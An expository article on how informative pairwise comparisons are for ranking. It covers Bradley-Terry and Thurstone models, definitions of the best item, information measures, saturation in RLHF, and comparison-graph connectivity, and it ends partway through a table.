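# How informative pairwise comparisons are for learning preferences and rankings

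## Pairwise comparisons and the models that turn them into rankings

A pairwise comparison records which of two items someone prefers. For example, a taster might name the better of two coffees, or an annotator might choose between two language model answers to a prompt. The record sometimes also includes context that both items share, such as the prompt. Statistical methods use a collection of these records to estimate a number for each item, rank all the items, or identify the best one. How much each record contributes depends on which two items it compares, what other comparisons are in the collection, and who made the choice.

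Psychologists and statisticians have worked with pairwise comparison data for about a century. In *Paired Comparisons*, the statistician Ralph Bradley named food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the most notable applications.

The obvious alternative to a comparison is a rating. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate the choice with an image search for "internet". One can show a person two images and ask which is more relevant, or show one image and ask for a number. The person who gives a number has to decide what a 7 means and apply that standard consistently across images, though a number appears to carry more information than a comparison, which yields at most one bit. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, point out that in many applications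 it is hard or even impossible to put quality on a numerical scale. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, add that absolute judgments can be expensive to collect or systematically biased, while people often find relative ones easier to give.

### The preference matrix

People do not always answer the same question the same way, and two people may disagree, so we describe comparisons by a preference probability p(i,j), the probability that item i wins when a judge compares it with item j. One of the two must win, so p(j,i) = 1 − p(i,j). Comparing an item with itself is uninformative, and p(i,i) is 1/2 by convention. If judges may declare a tie, a common approach is to give each item half a point, which on average is equivalent to picking the winner by coin toss.

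The preference matrix is the table of these probabilities for all pairs. Here is an invented one for four items, in which each entry is the probability that the row's item beats the column's item:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **B** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| **C** | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| **D** | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The gap of a pair is its preference probability minus one half. The sign of the gap shows which item wins more often, and its size shows by how much. For example, A has a gap of 0.05 over B, and B has a gap of 0.40 over D. The simple estimate of an item's preference probability against an opponent is the fraction of their comparisons that the item has won. The smaller the gap, the more comparisons it takes to be sure of its sign.

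With K items the matrix has K(K−1)/2 free entries, which is 6 for four items and 4,950 for a hundred. Estimating each one separately soon requires too many comparisons. The standard models have fewer parameters to estimate because they assume that all the entries can be computed from one score per item.

### Thurstone and Bradley-Terry

That number is the item's score, and the difference between two items' scores is their margin. A model of this type converts a margin into a preference probability.

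The psychologist Louis Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the judge. Someone who compares two specimens of handwriting reacts to each with some degree of felt excellence. Thurstone called whatever produces the reaction the "discriminal process", and declined to say whether it was psychical, neural or chemical, because the law did not depend on it. The reaction to the same specimen varies from one occasion to another, and the judge names the specimen that happened to produce the stronger reaction. In the simplest version, known as Case V, the difference between the two reactions equals the margin plus normally distributed noise, which gives

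p(i,j) = Φ((s(i) − s(j)) / σ),

where s(i) is the score of item i, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. It replaces the normal curve by the logistic function:

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))).

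If we give each item a positive strength a(i) = exp(s(i)), the formula becomes p(i,j) = a(i) / (a(i) + a(j)), so an item's probability of winning is its share of the pair's total strength. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same model, with scores in different units.

| Margin | Bradley-Terry probability | Gap | Odds of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 2.7 to 1 |
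| 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 55 to 1 |

The table shows why margin and gap need separate names. Increasing the margin from 0 to 1 changes the probability by 0.23, but increasing it from 2 to 4 changes the probability by only 0.10. Among lopsided pairs, large differences in score have very little effect on the answers.

Over most of the range, the choice between the two curves hardly matters. With σ set to 1.7, Thurstone's formula gives 0.72, 0.88 and 0.99 for margins of 1, 2 and 4. The curves differ more in the tails. At a margin of 4, the weaker item's chance of an upset is about 1 in 56 under Bradley-Terry and about 1 in 107 under Thurstone. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) helps explain why the logistic curve became the usual choice by collecting a number of separate motivations that lead to the same formula. It also proposes an explicit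 measure of a model's simplicity and shows that, under plausible constraints, Bradley-Terry maximises it. These results are a good reason to try the model first, but they are not evidence that people's choices follow it.

The assumption that each item has one score is strong, and the matrix above violates it, because no set of four Bradley-Terry scores reproduces all six entries. A's 0.55 probability of beating B corresponds to a score margin of 0.20, and B's 0.80 probability of beating C corresponds to a margin of 1.39. Margins add, so A should lead C by 1.59 and win 83% of the time, but the matrix gives 60%.

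### Fitting the scores

The usual way to estimate scores is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that would make the observed answers most probable. For both models this is a convex optimisation problem, as Shah and colleagues note, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck at an inferior one.

In a small example, four new items W, X, Y and Z are compared 22 times. W won 2 of its 5 comparisons against X and 1 of its 5 against Z; X won 5 of its 8 against Y; Z won 3 of its 4 against Y. Nobody compared W with Y, or X with Z. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.82 for Z, 0.04 for X, −0.42 for Y and −0.45 for W. These scores maximize the likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model because they make each item's expected number of wins, given the opponents it met, equal its actual number. X has the most wins, but it won eight of 13 comparisons, while Z won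 seven of nine. The fit also forecasts results for pairs that nobody compared, such as Z against X, which Z should win about 69% of the time.

Adding 10 to all four scores would fit the answers equally well, because the formulas use only the margins between scores, which would stay the same. Shah and colleagues therefore require the scores to sum to zero, as the four above do up to rounding. A score of zero then means that an item is average among these items, which doesn't show whether any of them is good.

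### Four things to learn

Someone collecting comparisons may want to learn the items' scores, their full order, which item is best, or the probability of the next answer. A comparison can be informative for one of these goals and useless for another.

Suppose the four-item preference matrix holds and we already know that A beats each of the other three. If "best" means the item that beats all the others, further comparisons of C with D cannot change which item is best. The full ranking does require these comparisons, because without a model that links the pairs, no others can determine which item ranks third. When the best item is still unknown, comparisons that don't involve it can also help find it. A beats D just 60% of the time, while B beats D 90% of the time, so comparing D with B rules D out much faster than comparing it with A. Saad and colleagues base their method for finding the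 best item on such comparisons.

A large error in the estimated scores can also have little effect on predictions. Under Bradley-Terry, a score margin of 4 gives a win probability of 0.982 and a margin of 6 gives 0.998, so mistaking one for the other barely changes the prediction for the next comparison. Shah and colleagues found a related difference in their error bounds. The accuracy of the recovered scores depends on how the compared pairs connect the items. The error relevant to predicting new comparisons, which weights each pair by how often it appeared in the data, shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the pattern of pairs.

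### Who is the best item?

With scores, the best item is the one with the highest score. A preference matrix without scores leaves room for several definitions.

A Condorcet winner is an item that beats every other item with probability above one half. In the example, it is A. An item's Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats in this sense, and the Copeland winner is the item with the highest score. An item's Borda score is its average probability of beating the other items, which is the same as its probability of beating an opponent drawn at random.

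| Item | Copeland score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.58 |
| B | 2 | 0.72 |
| C | 1 | 0.43 |
| D | 0 | 0.27 |

A wins by Condorcet's and Copeland's criteria, and B by Borda's. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, give an extreme example in which one t-shirt design beats each rival with probability 0.51, while another loses to that design but beats every other one with certainty. They think the second shirt should clearly win, and they add a statistical reason. A small error in estimating the 0.51s can stop the first shirt from being the Condorcet winner, whereas the Borda winner does not depend on entries so close to one half. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, disagree. They argue that people prefer the Condorcet winner to every alternative, so there is good reason to insist on choosing it where one exists. More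 data would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether to choose the option that never loses a head-to-head vote, which is A, or the one that does better against a randomly chosen rival, which is B.

The conflict also arises outside contrived cases. In the preference matrices that Zoghi and colleagues examined, the Copeland and Borda winners overlapped only about 51% of the time.

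Borda and Copeland winners always exist, up to ties, but a Condorcet winner may not, because preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Jamieson and colleagues found no Condorcet winner in the matrix they built from MSLR-WEB10k, a Microsoft dataset for ranking web search results. The Copeland criterion still gives an answer in such cases, but Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, object that clones, meaning items with identical rows in the matrix, can change the set of Copeland winners. In the three-item cycle, each item beats one other, so all three tie. If an exact copy of C is added, the preferences among A, B and C stay the same, but B becomes the only winner because it now beats two items.

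### Stochastic transitivity

The definitions of "best" agree when the matrix is orderly enough, and conditions called stochastic transitivity describe how orderly a matrix is. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that p(i,k) be at least 1/2 whenever p(i,j) and p(j,k) both are. If there are no ties, the items can then be ordered so that each one beats all those below it, which makes the top item a Condorcet winner. The example satisfies this condition with the order A, B, C, D.

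Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then p(i,k) is at least as large as both p(i,j) and p(j,k). The example violates this condition because A beats B at least half the time and B beats C with probability 0.80, but A beats C with probability only 0.60.

If A's probabilities rise to 0.80 against C and 0.90 against D, the strong condition holds throughout. A's Borda score rises to 0.75, ahead of B's 0.72, so A now wins on every definition. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026) prove in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* that the Condorcet winner always has the highest Borda score when the strong condition holds. If another item i beats an opponent, strong transitivity makes the Condorcet winner's probability of beating that opponent at least as high as i's. If i loses to the opponent, the Condorcet winner does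 better because it loses to nobody. The Condorcet winner also beats i directly, so its average cannot be lower than i's.

Every Thurstone or Bradley-Terry model satisfies the strong condition. If i leads j and j leads k, the margin between i and k is the sum of two nonnegative margins, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger margin means a larger probability. The converse fails, because a matrix can be strongly transitive even when no set of scores produces it. Someone who fits Bradley-Terry scores has therefore assumed, before looking at any data, that the conflict between A and B does not occur.

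### What unlimited data would reveal

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. Estimating an identifiable quantity can still take many comparisons. If p(A,B) is 0.51, a hundred comparisons will probably not show which item leads, and narrowing a 95% confidence interval to ±0.01 takes roughly 9,600. If the items are exactly tied, the estimate approaches 1/2 as comparisons accumulate, but Busa-Fekete and colleagues observe that no finite number of comparisons can decide which item is better.

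The common level of all scores is not identifiable, for the reason already given, so we fix their sum at zero by convention. A more serious problem occurs when judges compare A only with B and C only with D. Under Bradley-Terry, the data then determine the margin within each pair, but raising the scores of A and B together by any amount doesn't change the probability of any answer they give. The data therefore can't determine the full order or the best item, though we can still use them to learn to predict the next answer about A and B.

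Whether a quantity is identifiable also depends on the analyst's assumptions. Suppose judges compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Without a model, p(A,C) could be almost anything. Under Bradley-Terry, it follows from the other two probabilities. If the true preferences are those of the example matrix, the Bradley-Terry estimate converges to 0.83, although the true value is 0.60. More comparisons of the same two pairs would make the estimate more precise without correcting it, but comparing A with C directly would reveal the error.

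## How much a single comparison reveals

A judge comparing two items picks one of them. How much we learn from the choice depends on what we want to know and what we already know. Statisticians measure this in several ways, and these measures can rank the same pairs in opposite orders because they serve different purposes.

### How predictable the answer is

Entropy measures how hard the answer is to predict. If the first item wins with probability p, the entropy of the answer in bits is

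h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a comparison's outcome depends on p, the probability that the favourite wins. It is highest, at one bit, when p is 0.5. It falls to 0.47 bits at p = 0.9, because the outcome is easier to predict, and to zero at p = 1.

The entropy of an answer is an upper limit on how much we can learn from it about anything else, including the scores, but we may learn far less. For example, a fair coin toss also has an entropy of one bit, and we learn nothing about two coffees from it.

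### How precisely it measures the margin

Fisher information measures how much information an answer gives about the unknown margin m between two items. It is the squared slope of the log-probability of the answer as a function of m, averaged over the possible answers. Where the slope is steep, nearby values of m give the answer quite different probabilities, so the answer helps us tell them apart.

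Under the Bradley-Terry model, p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and the slope of p with respect to m is p(1 − p). If the first item wins, the log-probability of the answer is ln p, whose slope is p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p. If the second item wins, it is ln(1 − p), whose slope is −p. These answers occur with probabilities p and 1 − p, so the average squared slope is

I(m) = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Comparing the same pair n times gives n times as much information. The inverse of this total is a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate, and with many comparisons the standard error of the estimated margin is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). The last column of the table uses this approximation.

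| Margin | Preference probability | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Fisher information | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.105 | 238 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.018 | 1,415 |

Evenly matched pairs give the noisiest answers but the most precise estimates of the margin. If we record a win as 1 and a loss as 0, p(1 − p) is also the variance of the answer, which is largest when p is 0.5. After 100 comparisons, the fraction of wins estimates the preference probability with a standard error of 0.05 for an evenly matched pair and 0.013 for a pair with a margin of 4. To get the standard error of the margin, we divide by the slope of the curve, which is 0.25 for the even pair and 0.018 for the other. The result is 0.2 for the even pair and 0.75 for the other.

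### How well it separates two hypotheses

Fisher information is about distinguishing a margin from its immediate neighbours. To choose between two definite hypotheses, we need the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the true preference probability is p and a rival hypothesis puts it at q, the divergence is

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

One measure of how much a comparison reveals is the average amount by which its answer raises the log odds in favour of the true hypothesis over an alternative. When this average is zero, the two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the answers for that pair, so repeating the comparison cannot distinguish them.

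Suppose we want 20-to-1 evidence for the true margin over a rival hypothesis, which requires a total log-likelihood ratio of ln 20, or about 3.0. If the true margin is 0 and the rival is 2, each answer contributes 0.434 on average, so we need about 7 answers. If the true margin is 4 and the rival is 6, the difference is still 2, but each answer contributes only 0.020 on average, so we need about 148.

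Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, prove that the divergence between two margins equals half their squared difference multiplied by the Fisher information at some margin between them. Divergence is therefore small when the two margins are close together, and also when they are far apart but both lie where Fisher information is low.

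### Which item wins, and by how much

If we only want to know which item wins more often, we can compare the pair n times and take the majority. The majority names the wrong item only if the observed fraction of wins misses the preference probability by at least the gap. Hoeffding's lemma, which *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies to binary answers, limits how likely this is. If ε is the difference between the answer, recorded as 1 or 0, and its mean, then for any number a the average of exp(aε) is at most exp(a²/8). Applying this to n independent answers, with a set to four times the gap, shows that the probability of a wrong majority is at most exp(−2n × gap²). To keep it below a chosen error rate, it is enough to have

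n = ln(1/error) / (2 × gap²).

At an error rate of 5%, this gives the following numbers, set beside the cost of measuring the margin.

| Preference probability | Margin | Comparisons to learn which item wins | Comparisons to measure the margin with a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 600 | 101 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 24 | 133 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 8 | 526 |

The formula overestimates how many comparisons are needed. Direct calculation shows that the majority's error falls to 5% or less after about 270, 9 and 1 comparisons. One comparison is enough in the last case because a single answer is right 95% of the time when the preference probability is 0.95. However, someone who doesn't know the preference probability in advance can't rely on one comparison, because a single win looks the same whether the preference is strong or weak.

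The numbers of comparisons in the two columns move in opposite directions because measuring the margin means distinguishing it from slightly higher and lower values, while learning its sign means distinguishing it from zero and values of the opposite sign, which are far away when the margin is large. The divergence from an even match rises about a hundredfold down the table, from 0.005 at p = 0.55 to 0.13 at p = 0.75 and 0.49 at p = 0.95, while Fisher information falls to a fifth of its starting value. The formula for n approximates this divergence as 2 × gap², which is almost exact when the gap is small and too low when it is large.

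Near-ties are the best pairs for measuring how far apart two items are, but it takes fewer comparisons to learn which item ranks higher when the gap is large. Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024), in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, found the same pattern in a model that computes each item's score from its attributes, such as the contents of an X-ray image. Their Fisher information weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first item is preferred, so near-ties count most towards estimating the model. The main term in their bound on the chance of misordering a pair is close to zero when annotators almost always agree. The hardest pairs to order are those where annotators disagree and the model is still uncertain.

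### What we know already

The measures so far take the preference probabilities as given, but we collect comparisons because we don't know them. Expected information gain starts from our current beliefs, in the form of a probability distribution over the unknowns θ, which might be the items' scores. It is the average drop in the entropy of that distribution when we see the answer:

gain = H(θ) − E[H(θ | answer)].

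Here H is entropy and E is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely we currently think they are. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use an equivalent formula, in which the average is over the possible values of θ:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | θ)].

This version is easier to compute, because the answer has only two possible values while θ may have many dimensions. It also splits the uncertainty about the answer into two parts. The second term is answer noise, the unpredictability that would remain if we knew the scores exactly. Subtracting it leaves model uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the scores and is the only part that more data can reduce. Many papers call these two parts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively.

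Four possible states of belief about a pair show how the split works.

| What we believe about the preference probability | Entropy of the answer | Answer noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| It is 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| It is 0.45 or 0.55, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| It is 0.982 or 0.998 (margins 4 and 6), equally likely | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.005 |

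In each of the first three rows, we give each answer a 50% chance, so the answer's entropy is one bit. In the first row, we already know that the pair is evenly matched, so we learn nothing from the answer. In the second row, one answer moves the odds between the two hypotheses from 1:1 to 9:1. Our uncertainty about which hypothesis is right drops from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, which confirms the gain of 0.53 bits. A comparison is most informative when each hypothesis we still consider possible strongly predicts one answer and these predictions conflict.

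Houlsby and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for the gain under Thurstone's model when our belief about the margin is a normal distribution. With margins measured in standard deviations of the judge's noise, a belief centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 gives a gain of 0.28 bits. Once earlier answers have narrowed the standard deviation to 0.1, the gain is 0.005 bits, although the next answer is exactly as unpredictable as before. If the belief has a standard deviation of 1 but is centred on 2, the gain is 0.12 bits.

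A method that asks the question with the least predictable answer can therefore keep returning to a pair that we already know to be evenly matched. Houlsby and colleagues explain that this rule, called maximum entropy sampling, was designed for measurements with the same noise everywhere, where ignoring the noise doesn't change which question ranks first. In comparisons, the noise differs from pair to pair, so ignoring it can change which question the method picks.

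Expected information gain also depends on which unknown we want to learn about. In the last row of the table, the answer gives 0.005 bits about the size of the margin and none about which item wins, because the same item wins under both hypotheses. Houlsby and colleagues show how to compute the gain for some of the unknowns while averaging over the rest. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) warns that information about a model's parameters can be a poor guide to what improves its predictions, and that we have to specify which predictions we want to make before we can target them.

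The calculation also depends on reasonable beliefs. If we are wrongly certain that a pair is evenly matched, the expected gain is zero, even though comparing the pair would expose the mistake. Within these limits, the measure is a natural way for algorithms to choose the next question. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023), for example, uses it to decide which two options to show a decision maker whose utility function it is estimating.

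### Saturation

Suppose one item has beaten another in all 100 of their comparisons. We can be very confident that it is better, and 95% confident that the margin is at least 3.5, because at any smaller margin a run of 100 wins would have a probability below 5%. But we can't set an upper limit. A margin of 5 would produce such a run about half the time, a margin of 10 would produce it 99.5% of the time, and a margin of 50 would almost guarantee it. Because the run becomes more likely as the margin grows, the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite.

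This is saturation. When one item nearly always wins, the preference probability is close to 1 for a wide range of margins, and the answers barely constrain which of them is right. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* writes the slope p(1 − p) in a form that shows how quickly the information disappears:

p(1 − p) = 1 / (2 + exp(m) + exp(−m)).

For large margins, the information from one comparison is close to exp(−m), so each additional unit of margin multiplies the number of comparisons we need by about 2.7. Estimating a margin of 10 with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 550,000 comparisons, against 100 for an evenly matched pair. Thurstone's model has the same problem, since its curve flattens even faster in the far tails.

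Saturation does little harm to predictions of the next answer, but it makes the scores themselves harder to estimate. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error in estimated scores grows without limit if the scores can be arbitrarily large. Their error bounds therefore assume a known limit on the size of any score and include a factor with p(1 − p) in its denominator, evaluated at the largest margin this limit allows.

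Many other guarantees acquire a similar factor because their proofs use standard statistical tools to bound the error in the predicted preference probabilities, then divide by the slope p(1 − p) to bound the error in the margin. An error of 0.00001 in the probability corresponds to an error of 0.00004 in the margin at an even match, but about 0.2 at a margin of 10. A guarantee has to hold for every pair, so the proof uses the smallest possible slope, and the error bound grows exponentially with the largest margin. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, note that this factor exceeds 22,000 if scores can lie anywhere between −5 and 5.

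If margins add, as they do under Bradley-Terry, intermediate items can help estimate a large margin. For example, a margin of 10 can be split into five steps of margin 2. Dividing the same number of comparisons equally among these steps gives an estimate of the total margin with about one-ninetieth of the variance of direct comparisons.

### Avoiding exponential growth in learning from human feedback

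Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of a language model's responses to train the model. Theoretical work on RLHF usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model and calls a response's score its reward. Large margins are likely in this setting. For example, when a question has only one correct answer, nearly everyone will prefer a correct response to a wrong one.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies online RLHF, in which the model generates new responses for comparison as it trains. R_max is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, which is the largest possible margin. The paper reports that, for all earlier methods, the known bounds on the number of comparisons grow exponentially with R_max. Earlier researchers had conjectured that this might be unavoidable.

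They argue that the growth reflects a real weakness in how these methods collect data. Several methods compare a response from the model in training with one from a fixed starting model. Once the model in training has improved, its responses almost always win, even when they are far from the best. The comparisons then reveal little about how to improve the model further.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent at intervals. The starting model is the first opponent, and the algorithm trains a new model to beat it nearly as often as the best possible model would. If the opponent is weak, the best possible model would win almost every time, so the new model must win much more than half the time, which requires its reward to exceed the opponent's by at least some constant amount. The new model then becomes the next opponent. After about R_max rounds, the opponent is strong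 enough to keep margins small. They prove that when a response's reward is at most 1 above its opponent's, its shortfall in reward from the best response is at most 20 R_max times its shortfall in win probability. The factor is therefore linear in R_max rather than exponential.

The resulting bound on the number of comparisons is proportional to R_max⁷, which still grows steeply but much more slowly than exp(R_max). Doubling R_max from 10 to 20 multiplies the bound by 128, while exp(R_max) grows by a factor of about 22,000. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are a linear function of known features, but Chen and colleagues also extend it to more general models.

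The SE-POPO experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model in place of human judges. On new prompts like those used in training, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier method with an exponential bound, and 72.4% for repeated rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not deliberately explore. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the three methods scored 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1. These differences are modest. The experiments varied the prompts and the evaluator rather than the range of rewards, so they do not directly test the predicted growth with that range.

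Chen and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that bears more closely on saturation. They used DPO to train on pairs of responses, one from the latest model and the other from either the same model or the starting model. When the starting model supplied the other response, the distribution of rewards changed little between the second and third rounds, while it kept shifting when the latest model supplied both. But after the third round, the win rates against the starting model were close, at 89.4% and 91.2%. Win rates against a weak opponent also saturate, so they are a poor way to compare strong models.

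According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a later line of work avoids the exponential factor by minimising shortfalls in preference probability instead of reward. Two papers from September 2026 keep reward as the objective and study dueling bandits, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. They measure success by regret, the total shortfall in reward of the chosen options relative to the best one. Since both options count towards regret, an algorithm that does well ends up comparing options that are both close to the best. The margin between them is then small and p(1 − p) is close to 1/4, so these comparisons measure margins well.

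Zhang and colleagues pick the option that currently looks best and pair it with an opponent chosen partly because plausible models disagree about the margin between the two. When rewards are linear in d features and lie between −B and B, their regret after T comparisons is at most of the order of

d√(BT) + d²B² / s²,

where s is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest possible margin, 2B. The term that grows with the square root of T has no exponential factor. The exponential factor remains in the second term, which covers comparisons made while the estimated margins were still badly wrong and grows at most logarithmically with T.

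Ben Yahmed and colleagues choose both options together, favouring pairs with high estimated rewards and an uncertain margin. For linear rewards, their bound is of order d√T + d³/s. They conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. This is true of the first term, but that term may dominate only after a very large number of comparisons. With a single feature and rewards between −5 and 5, a rough calculation that ignores constants and logarithms suggests that the first term overtakes the second after about 490 million comparisons for their bound and 3 × 10¹⁹ for that of Zhang and colleagues. Actual performance can be much better than these upper bounds. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, Ben Yahmed and colleagues' algorithm had lower regret than all the existing methods they tested except one, which did about as well.

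## How the choice of pairs determines what can be learned

When margins add, comparisons of A with B and of B with C also give an estimate of the margin between A and C, which contains the errors from both sets of comparisons. How accurately we can estimate a margin therefore depends on the chains of comparisons linking the two items, as well as on the information in each comparison. Most of the theory concerns fixed designs, in which someone chooses the pairs and the number of comparisons for each before seeing any answers.

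### The comparison graph

The comparison graph has a node for each item and an edge between any two items that judges have compared. Each edge has a weight, which here is the pair's share of all comparisons. The graph's Laplacian is a matrix that holds the same information. The entry for two different items is minus the weight of their edge, and an item's diagonal entry is the total weight of its edges. Suppose judges divide their comparisons equally among A–B, B–C and C–D. The graph is then a path, and its Laplacian is

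| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 |

If L is the Laplacian, w(i,j) is the weight of an edge and v is any list of scores, then

vᵀLv = Σ w(i,j) (v(i) − v(j))²,

where the sum runs over all pairs. The result is large if the scores in v differ a lot between items that judges often compare. It is zero when all the scores are equal, so the smallest eigenvalue of a Laplacian is always zero. This is the algebraic form of a fact we have already met, that comparisons can't determine the common level of the scores.

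The second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian L, written λ₂, is called the graph's algebraic connectivity. It is the smallest value that vᵀLv can take when the scores in v average zero and their squares sum to one. It therefore measures how much information the comparisons give about the pattern of score differences that is hardest to detect.

If no edge joins two groups of items, λ₂ is zero, as in the earlier example where judges compared A only with B and C only with D. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out that no amount of data can then determine the order of two items from different groups, so each group has its own scale.

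### Chains of wins

A connected graph makes the scores identifiable, but a finite set of answers may still have no finite maximum likelihood estimate. This happens when an item never loses, and it can also happen with a group of items. If A and B have each beaten C and D every time they met, raising the scores of A and B by the same amount always increases the likelihood, even if A and B have traded wins with each other.

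In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford showed that finite and unique Bradley-Terry scores exist if and only if, however we split the items into two nonempty sets, some item in the first set has beaten some item in the second. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, these three comparisons meet the condition, and the estimated scores are equal. If an item lost all of its comparisons, the condition fails no matter how many comparisons were made.

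We can check Ford's condition only once the answers are in. To plan a study, we need to know how likely it is to hold. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) uses a simpler condition that guarantees it, namely that the graph is connected and each item in every compared pair has won at least once. With d items, the probability that this fails is at most

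d(d − 1) × (r / (1 + r))ᴸ,

where r is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest and L is the smallest number of comparisons for any compared pair. For four equally good items and ten comparisons per pair, the bound is 1.2%. If the best and worst of the four differ by a margin of 4, it takes about 300 comparisons per pair to bring the bound down to 5%.

The simpler condition, that each item in a compared pair beats the other at least once, is often stricter than necessary. When judges compare many different pairs, one item can win every comparison within a pair and the chains of wins can still run through other items. There are no other routes in a path, or in a star, where one item is compared with all the others and they are never compared with each other, so every compared pair must have wins both ways.

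Bong and Rinaldo give a condition that takes account of the whole graph. They weight each edge by the Fisher information it supplies about its margin, which is the number of comparisons times p(1 − p). If the connectivity of this weighted graph is at least 2 ln d, where d is the number of items, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√d. With 10,000 items, a connectivity of about 18.4 guarantees a risk of at most 2%. With 100 items, the upper bound on the risk is 20%, although the actual risk may be much lower.

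Analysts can also change the estimator. Shah and colleagues maximise the likelihood only over scores within a known limit, which always gives a finite answer, but Bong and Rinaldo object that in many settings nobody knows the limit. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) studies an estimator that adds a small amount to the win counts, about a fifth of a win when there are 100 items. It proves that the estimated strengths converge to the true ones as the number of items grows, if any two items share a fixed proportion of all the items as common opponents and the range of strengths grows slowly enough. Neither method helps with a disconnected graph, because any estimated difference between the groups would come from the added assumption.

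### Variance as electrical resistance

When Ford's condition holds, the next thing to ask is how precise the estimated margins are. If judges compare i and j a total of n(i,j) times, the edge between them supplies n(i,j) × p(i,j) × (1 − p(i,j)) units of information about their margin. The Laplacian with these weights is the Fisher information matrix for all the scores together. In large samples, the variance of the estimated margin between any two items is

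variance = xᵀM⁺x,

where M is the information matrix, M⁺ is its pseudoinverse (an inverse that leaves out the common level of the scores), and x has 1 for the first item, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest.

The same formula gives the resistance between two points in an electrical circuit. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat each edge as a wire whose conductance equals the edge's information. They send one unit of current into the network at i and take it out at j. The voltage difference between i and j is the effective resistance, which is the resistance of a single wire that could replace the whole network between them.

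The rules for combining wires then have a statistical meaning. A wire's resistance, which is one over its conductance, is the variance we would get if we estimated the margin from that pair alone. Resistances in series add because the variances of independent errors add when we sum the margins along a chain. Conductances in parallel add because the information from independent estimates of the same margin adds.

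Suppose we have four items of nearly equal quality and a budget of 600 comparisons. Each comparison supplies about 0.25 units of information.

| Pairs compared | Comparisons per pair | Variance of the A–D margin | Average variance over all six margins | Connectivity λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A–B–C–D | 200 | 0.06 | 0.033 | 0.20 |
| Star with B at the centre | 200 | 0.04 | 0.030 | 0.33 |
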